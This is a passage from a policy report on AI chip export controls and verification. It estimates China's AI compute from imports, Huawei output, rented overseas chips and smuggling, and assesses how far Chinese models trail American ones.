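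Taps and sensors outside the chip might be easier to agree on. They are much simpler than an AI chip, both sides could take them apart, and some versions would work with existing chips from both Nvidia and Huawei. They also don't have to be impossible to break into. Ansari argues for the standard nuclear inspectors use, in which seals and cameras show that someone has interfered, and the inspectors then demand an explanation.

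Negotiators would also have to decide whether a device only reports or can switch chips off too. Some designs make a chip stop working unless a government regularly renews its licence. If only Washington could renew licences, China would be buying chips that the United States could disable during a crisis over Taiwan. Requiring several governments to approve each licence would be fairer, but if both Washington and Beijing had to agree, either could shut down the other's data centres by not answering. Ansari calls shared approval speculative and says nobody has built a prototype. Devices that only report would be much easier for both countries to accept, and each government would still decide what to do with the reports.

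### Better methods and dispersed training

Even a perfect count of chips would do less to limit AI development each year, because improved algorithms need less compute. The MIRI drafters cite an estimate that compute requirements fall threefold a year. At that rate, their limit of 16 unmonitored H100-equivalents would have to drop to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the drafters consider impractical and wrong. Algorithms can also improve suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven.

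This is why the draft agreement restricts research as well as training. Its drafters think verification is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence services to look for secret projects. Inspectors would also check permitted training runs for unapproved techniques, since finding one would suggest that someone had done banned research.

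Research would be the hardest part of the agreement for governments to verify. A new idea may leave no physical trace, and the experiments behind it can be small. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that AI systems have begun to automate more of their own development, so tracking human researchers will reveal less over time. The draft lets companies keep running existing models, but its drafters warn that once a model can do much of AI research by itself, governments would have to control how companies use models as well as how they train them. That would require more intrusive inspections.

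Developers are also learning to train models on chips that are far apart. According to Ansari, startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are small, and the method doesn't yet threaten a limit set near the frontier. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would find a dispersed cluster harder to recognise than one in a single large building.

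### Limiting perplexity instead of compute

A limit on what models can do, rather than on the compute used to train them, would not become outdated as methods improve. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure of what models can do. He argued that developers should use it to compare their models and to set shared safety standards (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

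Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses between when predicting the next word fragment, so lower is better. Developers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's own unpublished code was about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could monitor their models' behaviour well enough.

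A limit on a model's loss has an advantage over a limit on the FLOP used to train it. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a third of the compute, a compute limit allows it to train a better one, while a loss limit still stops it at the same loss. A commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers perplexity, which is calculated from loss, to compute for this reason.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan argues that if developers limited only loss, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning,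 which might be more dangerous. The companies' loss figures also aren't comparable, because each company tests its models on its own code.

Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning is hard to answer with any limit on loss alone. MIRI's compute limits do count reinforcement learning, so using both kinds of limit could close some of the gaps in each. A treaty could cap the total compute of a run and also require the finished model to stay within set limits on loss and on capability test scores.

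The larger problem between rival countries would be who does the measuring. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several independent organisations work inside the company, with access similar to its own risk assessment teams'. China would probably not trust evaluators invited by an American company, and Washington would have the same doubts about those invited by a Chinese one.

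The two governments could instead write a secret test together and run it on the neutral cluster they would use to repeat parts of training runs. Neither side's developers could train on the answers, and the test would score both countries' models on the same scale. But it would cover only the models that developers handed over, so inspectors would still have to count chips to find out whether there were others.

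## How Chinese AI firms obtain computing power

Chinese AI firms have five sources of compute: chips they bought before the controls, later legal imports, chips made in China, data centres abroad, and smuggled chips. Outsiders can estimate the first three fairly well from company accounts. Estimates for data centres abroad and smuggled chips are mostly guesswork, although together they may supply more than half of the total.

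ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total for all five at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of the world's stock, as of about the end of 2025.

| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports before October 2022 | 63,000 | See next row |
| Legal imports from October 2022 | 400,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 for both rows together |
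| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips abroad that Chinese firms use remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A colleague, Nick Corvino, instead estimated how much compute Chinese firms need to train and run their models. ChinaTalk reports that he also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two men did not share their numbers until both had finished, but Corvino admits to a good deal of guessing and says their errors may simply cancel out.

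A Chinese government speech, cited by a reader of the first estimate, put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials counted 16-bit operations, or about 800,000 if they counted 8-bit ones. The higher figure is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China.

### Chips that China bought legally

China's stock of AI chips from before the controls is small by today's standards. Chinese buyers probably got about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips between 2020 and October 2022, and these have the computing power of only 62,000 H100s. After the controls began, they bought much more computing power in chips that Nvidia designed to stay within the limits. The A800 and H800 added about 155,000 H100-equivalents in a year. The H20 added another 224,000 before Washington stopped its sale in April 2025.

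These figures understate how useful the H20 is for inference, which depends more on memory. The 1.5 million or so H20s that Chinese firms bought have as much memory bandwidth as almost 1.8 million H100s.

Licensed sales of the H200 have been much slower to start. In May 2026 the US government approved sales to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, ByteDance, JD.com and Lenovo, but the deals then waited for Chinese regulators, according to the news site Forkast. In the quarter ending 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper family, which includes the H200. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

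Beijing's restrictions are one likely reason. Reuters found that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. At the speed and utilisation assumed in earlier sections, 10,000 chips can do 3.1×10^25 FLOP in 90 days, a sixteenth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Another 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. If Beijing let them in, these chips would add more compute than all of China's legal imports through 2025.

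The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If each chip cost, say, $30,000, $2.4 billion would pay for about 80,000. The Institute for Progress had earlier put the number of H200s made for China at 250,000, and said that Nvidia was reportedly moving production capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in other quarters or may still own many of the chips, but the 600,000 figure could also be too high.

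### Huawei and its Chinese rivals

Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the compute in ChinaTalk's domestic total. Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. Its expected output for 2026, the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, would nearly double China's stock of domestic compute. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). That averages $3 billion a quarter, not much more than Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the autumn.

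The other Chinese designers are far smaller. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, Baidu's Kunlunxin 200,000, Cambricon 170,000 and Hygon 160,000. Together with five smaller companies, they have shipped about 1.2 million chips, but these chips average a sixth of an H100's processing power.

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of both versions with Nvidia's chips, and adds the H100's memory bandwidth and an 8-bit speed for the B300 from earlier sections.

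| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | 4-bit operations per second (trillions) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | about 2,000 | Not supported | 3,350 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 4,500 | 13,500 | 8,000 |

Huawei's 950DT has about half the 8-bit speed of an Nvidia chip that came out four years earlier. Its lower price narrows the gap with Nvidia's B300. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 $40,000, the B300 does 3.4 times as many 4-bit operations per dollar, while the two are level on memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei also links more chips in one fast network, with 384 in its CloudMatrix system compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. It plans to link 8,192 by the end of 2026. But in a network that large, data between distant chips has to pass through shared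 connections that can become congested, and Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well it performs.

SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's processors, can't buy EUV machines. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next generation. A designer can make up for this with larger pieces of silicon, but then yield, the share that come out working, falls quickly. In the simplest model:

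yield = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

Huawei's previous chip, the 910C, used two processors of about 6.65 cm² each, and the 950 uses two of about 4 cm². At 0.2 defects per cm² (an illustrative figure, since SMIC does not publish its own), 26% of the larger processors would work and 45% of the smaller ones, so SMIC would get 70% more working silicon from each wafer by making the smaller ones. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei made the processors smaller. Huawei could use the larger ones earlier because TSMC reportedly made many of them.

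High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit for now. Before the American controls of December 2024, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the last of these to go into chips in 2026, and China's main memory maker, CXMT, is only starting to produce replacements. Of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will probably make in 2026, about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half of the total will be 950PRs, which seem to have ordinary, slower memory. Huawei intends these for the first stage of inference, when a model processes the user's text, because that stage needs less bandwidth than generating the answer.

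If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. CXMT is projected to expand from 5,000 wafers a month for this memory at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, but Nvidia's supply and the speed of its chips are growing too. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be a large supply by today's standards, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028.

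CFR calculated that Huawei's output in 2026 would be only about 4% of Nvidia's even if Huawei made two million chips, which CFR considered a very aggressive assumption. Epoch AI's estimate for the year uses the chips' rated speeds, and Huawei's less mature software lowers the real figure further.

Chinese developers are starting to use Huawei's chips for some of the work on leading models. DeepSeek said in April 2026 that it had optimised its V4 model for Ascend chips, and Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used them for part of the training. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that "training" can mean the expensive first stage or the lighter work that follows, and that Huawei did not say which it meant.

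### Renting chips abroad

ChinaTalk estimates that overseas data centres give Chinese firms more compute than any other source. Many of these sites have Nvidia's newest chips, which the firms can't legally buy for use in China. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has access to a large cluster that Oracle runs in Johor, Malaysia, and has also worked with Nvidia through Aolani Cloud. Tencent and Alibaba have projects across Southeast Asia, and a smaller Chinese developer, INF Tech, uses chips there too. Some firms have also sent staff abroad. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with training data, built models in data centres there and planned to take them home.

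No company has published how much compute it rents in this way. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. It therefore estimated a range of possible sizes for each known project from tender documents and news reports, then multiplied the total by a factor to account for undiscovered projects. A Monte Carlo simulation, which drew random values from these ranges 200,000 times, gave a median of 1,026,000 H100-equivalents.

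*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives an even wider range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, and the post estimates how much of what American developers don't rent could be going to Chinese customers. The upper limit reflects how little is known more than it provides a serious estimate, since it would give China more than three times ChinaTalk's total.

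A developer in Beijing can train a model on rented chips in Johor without slowing the run much, because during training chips mainly exchange data with other chips in the same building. The time signals take to travel to China is therefore a weak reason to doubt, as ChinaTalk does, that Chinese firms can use rented chips for large training runs. Distance would matter if the developer tried to combine Johor with a site in China. China's own limits on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle, as one of ChinaTalk's readers pointed out. ChinaTalk's median estimate would be enough for six simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's, but only if the chips were in a few large sites.

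The November 2026 rule puts much of this compute at risk because operators that already serve large Chinese customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027. Oracle is American, so it doesn't need the new licence for shipments to Malaysia, but it could still need one because it serves ByteDance. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that the rule would affect China much more than blacklisting a single company (AsiaOne).

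How much ByteDance and the others lose depends on the exemption for recommender systems, which they run on a huge scale, and on how officials handle the applications. Chinese firms can still rent chips in data centres inside the United States, because the rule covers only chips that go abroad.

### Estimating how many chips smugglers bring in

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), an American think tank, made the first detailed estimate of how many AI chips are smuggled into China. It put the 2024 total at about 140,000, but said the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year. CNAS extrapolated from known cases, multiplying the likely number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year.

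ChinaTalk used CNAS's figure for 2024 and made its own for 2025, when smugglers could get the faster Blackwell chips and Chinese firms had lost legal access to the H20 for several months. Its model first gave 240,000 H100-equivalents for the year. ChinaTalk raised that estimate by 30%, to 312,000, after US prosecutors accused several people at Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting Nvidia chips worth about $2.5 billion.

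Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) makes two estimates of the same quantity, because somebody has to take each smuggled chip out of the legal supply chain and somebody in China has to receive it. For the first, Epoch AI listed the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports in 2024 and 2025:

| Alleged case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
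| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| All others | about 27,000 | about 30,000 |
| Total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

Epoch AI then reduced the total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China. In the Supermicro case, for example, prosecutors state only that servers worth $510 million arrived there, though they imply that most of the rest did too. Finally, Epoch AI raised the total to account for undiscovered smuggling. It assumed that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of smuggled compute, a rate it based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

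The second estimate started with the dealers. It assumed that between 38 and 150 dealers operated in 2024, most selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added something for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave about 700,000. A weighted blend of the two approaches came to 660,000 through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. With this figure in place of ChinaTalk's, China's total compute would be just over 3 million.

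Estimates of total smuggled compute depend more on the share assumed to go undetected than on any single known case. If investigators find 80% of smuggled compute, the total is not much larger than what is already public, but if they find 10%, it is several times larger. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and research on tax fraud can't settle the question.

Customs records provide a check that doesn't depend on this guess. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the difference were all AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That makes the low end of the range more plausible, since Malaysia would be only one of several routes.

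### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

The second-largest case in Epoch AI's list concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese technology firms. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it found servers containing about 86,000 chips. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or at a site Nvidia didn't visit, in which case they would count as rented chips, if they count at all.

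C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's ownership was hard to trace and that some of its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Commerce Department investigators began examining the company in 2024. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* summarises New York Times reporting that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025, citing permission from the official who oversees BIS, and that the Justice Department later requested and took over the case. The newspaper relied mainly on unnamed officials, and the Commerce Department says it followed the rules. As of 1 December 2026, prosecutors had announced no charges.

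Congress is meanwhile investigating what Nvidia knew about the diversion. House investigators questioned Jensen Huang for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Huang says Nvidia was unaware of it, so a Republican senator has demanded the letters in which the Commerce Department may have warned the company about Megaspeed, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026).

Two days later Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, where members of both parties asked about smuggling and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, as Hendrix describes. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the chairman. He said Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman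 (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

Analysts can learn little about the scale of smuggling from Huang's admission, but it ends a dispute over whether the amount is significant. The committee could improve the estimates more by obtaining Nvidia's records of which chips the company found at which sites.

### How China compares with the United States

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own about 71% of the world's AI compute, equivalent to about 14 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owns the equivalent of about 5 million, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute available to all Chinese firms from every source. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had access to the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, nearly as much as there was in all of China.

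The size of the American lead depends on what one counts. The table combines figures from Epoch AI and ChinaTalk and shows stocks in H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, unless otherwise noted.

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new AI compute since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Chips owned, without smuggled or rented ones | 14 million (five companies) | 1 million | 14 to 1 |
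| Chips owned, with smuggled ones | 14 million (five companies) | 1.7 million | 8 to 1 |
| All compute in use, with rented chips | 14 million (five companies) | 2.8 million | 5 to 1 |
| Largest known data centre, late 2026 | 1.2 million (Colossus 2) | 81,000 (Horinger) | 14 to 1 |
| Main chip designer's output in 2026 | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) | 26 to 1 |

The American ownership figures understate the lead by leaving out smaller companies such as xAI, and overstate it slightly by including some chips that Chinese firms rent. Nvidia sells to the whole world, so the last ratio compares the two chip industries rather than the two countries' supplies. Nvidia's total also excludes Google's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice what Huawei will make in the whole year.

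A tighter American rule could have the most effect on rented chips. If Chinese firms lost all of them, their compute would fall from 2.8 million H100-equivalents to about 1.8 million, and the American lead would grow from five times to about eight times. To get close to that, BIS would have to refuse most licences and narrow the exemption for recommender systems, and Congress would have to extend the limits to data centres inside the United States. Cloud companies would also have to report their Chinese customers, because the government can't enforce the limits without measuring how much compute those customers rent.

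Washington could also end licensed H200 sales at any time, but this would change little at present because Nvidia has stopped shipping. The chips in Hong Kong have already left the United States, and Beijing is holding them up. Location checks and more investigators would reduce smuggling but not stop it, and they would not bring back chips already in China.

American rules cannot remove the compute that Chinese firms already have at home or stop SMIC from making more chips. The United States and its allies can slow that production by withholding chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei's forecasts show how much these restrictions matter. The chips already in China will also make up a smaller share of the world's computing power each year, because the computing power of new AI chips sold worldwide is growing about 2.5-fold annually.

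## What the controls have done to Chinese models and businesses

Chinese firms have about a fifth as much compute as the five largest American owners, yet their best models are only a few months behind the best American ones. Opponents of the controls can take this as evidence that the controls have failed, while supporters can reply that Chinese models would be level or ahead without them. The gap alone can't show which side is right, because nobody can observe what DeepSeek or Alibaba would have built with as many Nvidia chips as they wanted.

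### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Suppose Chinese models are four months behind American ones. If they would have been only one month behind without the controls, the controls have delayed Chinese developers by three months. But if American companies' bigger budgets would have kept them four months ahead anyway, the controls have not widened the gap.

More efficient training methods can hide a chip shortage. A developer that halves the compute a model needs can lose half its chips and still release the same model on the same day. Outsiders see no delay, but the developer could have trained a better model with all its chips.

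A chip shortage also makes it harder for China to keep its researchers. The writer Dan Wang says in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that Chinese researchers move to the United States partly for the salaries and partly because they get much more compute there.

Chinese developers have also trained their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. This makes up for some of the research they lack the chips to do. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had begun policing distillation much more aggressively in September. Chinese researchers say that the newest American models put a kind of statistical fingerprint in their text and give suspicious accounts weaker answers.

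In October, researchers at DeepSeek estimated in internal discussions that the gap between the best American and Chinese models, then three to six months, could widen to nine months if distillation became impossible. The estimate was informal and the report of it is second-hand, but the researchers were well placed to make it.

For most of this period, the controls did not cover chips rented abroad, which make up more than a third of ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese compute. BIS began requiring licences for them only in November 2026. Models released so far therefore reflect a partial restriction, and the first ones trained entirely under the new rule will probably not appear until well into 2027.

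### How far behind the models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the programmer and author Raschka (2026) measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. He compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many tests on one scale. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

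The lag depends on which K3.1 Pro release date one uses. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out, but customers could use the model through Moonshot's own service from 23 October, which makes the lag 52 days. By this method, the lag then grows by one day each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model.

In Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as K3.1 Pro, although Amazon has no trouble getting chips legally. Having plenty of chips evidently doesn't guarantee a good model. But America's strongest developers keep their best models closed, so Ergo's lag is weak evidence of what the country can do.

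For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of four months on its index of general capability. It had earlier estimated a lag of three months.

The gap is larger in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares models on a version of Epoch AI's index made up of cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model in October was GLM-5.3, from Zhipu AI, which is known abroad as Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores:

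| Model | Released | Cybersecurity score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) and GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | By October 2026 | 171 |

GLM-5.3 falls between American models from March and April, so it was four or five months behind when Zhipu announced it in August. By mid-October, those American models were six to seven months old. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

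Britain's AISI gets similar results with its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In December, its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's June model in three new simulated networks and concluded that the gap had broadly held.

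Standard tests may overstate how capable Chinese models are. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot reports a score of 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, less than a percentage point behind Claude Opus 5.5. But K3.1 Pro came only 13th in Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they handle real users' tasks (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). When Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks.

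### What a small gap leaves out

Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and spends three months testing it before release in April. A Chinese company finishes an equally good one in July and releases it at once. The public gap is three months, but the Chinese company is six months behind. American developers have good reason to hold back models that are useful for hacking, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

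A developer also needs chips to run a model after training it. If the United States and China had equally good models and used the same share of their compute to run them, the United States could run about five times as many copies, based on the earlier estimates of each country's compute. Those copies could write software, serve customers or do research. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) uses a ratio of nine to one and thinks this advantage matters more than a few months' lead in models. He expects it to grow as AI improves, because compute will increasingly take the place of skilled workers.

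Chinese models don't have to run on Chinese chips, however. Bresnick points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (2026) that American chips and cloud services help them spread. An American or European company can download Moonshot's K3.1 Pro and run it on American hardware, so a chip shortage in China limits Moonshot's own service more than the use of its model.

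Developers also need compute for research, because they try many ideas at small scale before committing to a large training run. With five times the chips, a developer can try more ideas at once. Parrack considers the objection that China could pool its chips for one developer while the United States could not. Pooling would help with a single large run, but each experiment would still take chips away from that run or from customers. Pooling would also require large sites, and Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, expect Huawei's flagship site to remain far behind SpaceX's Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

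### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's V3 model made the company a symbol of what Chinese engineers could do with limited hardware. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report", from December 2024, says the company trained the model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips in less than two months. The H800's connections to other chips were less than half as fast as the H100's. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips, and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

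DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. In January 2025 DeepSeek followed V3 with R1, a reasoning model that was 130 days behind the best closed models by Raschka's method.

DeepSeek released its next major version, V4, in April 2026, sixteen months after V3. Between the two releases, its training run on Huawei chips failed. Beijing had pushed the company to use those chips, so the controls were at most an indirect cause of the failure. The largest version of V4, which DeepSeek trained partly on Huawei's chips, has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3. In AISI's tests, it was one of the two open-weight models that came within four to seven months of the frontier.

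### Moonshot

According to The Information, Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and these played a vital role in training Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter model it announced in July 2026. After BIS began requiring licences for remote access in November, Moonshot scrapped a planned $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

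Losing $150 million would hurt a startup badly. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, that money would pay for 50 million chip-hours, or about 5,700 chips for a year. If these were B200s, they would equal about 13,000 H100s. Over the year, at the speed and utilisation assumed in earlier sections, they could do about 1.6×10^26 FLOP, a third of the compute used to train Grok 4.

K3.1 Pro, from October, keeps K3's base model. Moonshot gave it much more reinforcement learning, covering hundreds of kinds of task, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Moonshot also replaced some of the model's attention layers, which relate each word fragment (token) to earlier ones, with "sparse" layers that look at only some of them. This reduces the computation needed for long tasks. As an illustration, full attention makes about 500 billion comparisons per layer in a text of a million tokens. If each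 token looked at only 2,000 others, there would be about 2 billion, plus the work of choosing which ones to look at.

Moonshot no longer undercuts American companies by much. K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A version that runs two to three times as fast costs twice as much. K3 was already expensive in July, when Willison quoted a cost of $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Scarce chips may have raised Moonshot's prices, but the company could also be charging more because its models are better.

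### Zhipu

BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, so its suppliers need a licence even for weaker American chips that other Chinese firms can buy freely.

Zhipu's models save compute in the same ways as Moonshot's. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, Zhipu modified a form of DeepSeek's sparse attention for GLM-5.2, which made longer inputs practical. It didn't train a new base model for GLM-5.3, and says that "every gain comes from post-training", as quoted in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. Skipping the stage of training that uses the most compute makes sense for a company short of chips, though developers with more chips also get several releases out of one base model.

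Zhipu's GLM-5.2 cost $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. Its output price was less than half that of Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. This difference makes it hard to attribute either company's prices to a chip shortage. Chinese firms with few chips might charge more to limit demand, or less because their models need less computation.

### Alibaba

Alibaba sells cloud computing, develops the Qwen models and designs its own chips, so the controls affect it in several ways. On 19 November 2026, three days after BIS released its rule on remote access, Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres around the world. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent also warned of effects on its business, and that the two companies' warnings covered delays and possible cuts to expansion.

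Alibaba's results up to then show no sign of trouble. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that its revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53% to nearly 61 billion yuan ($9 billion) in the quarter from July to September. Capital spending rose 60% to 50.5 billion yuan, almost a fifth of total revenue. A consultant told Chan that Chinese companies still had a lot of "untapped demand" for Alibaba's AI services. Alibaba has money and customers, so its cloud business depends mostly on whether it can get enough good chips.

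Alibaba's chip business benefits from the same shortage. In September, Alibaba's chief executive called its new Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China. Because Nvidia's best chips are unavailable, Alibaba's own cloud is a guaranteed first customer, and other Chinese buyers have fewer alternatives.

### Whether the controls slowed these firms

Moonshot's cancelled deal is the most direct evidence of harm, because the company dropped a specific purchase after a specific rule. Alibaba's warning is weaker evidence, since companies routinely list risks that never materialise. A researcher at a leading Chinese technology firm also told The Information that he and many colleagues were thinking of giving up training AI models.

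Most of this evidence concerns what will happen after November 2026. The measured gaps did not widen steadily before then. Epoch AI's average gap in general capability rose from three months to four, while AISI's range for cybersecurity fell. The tests also changed, which makes the trend harder to read. SemiAnalysis divides its history of the gap into eras because the tests used to measure the frontier in 2023 included simple multiple-choice questions that can't distinguish today's models.

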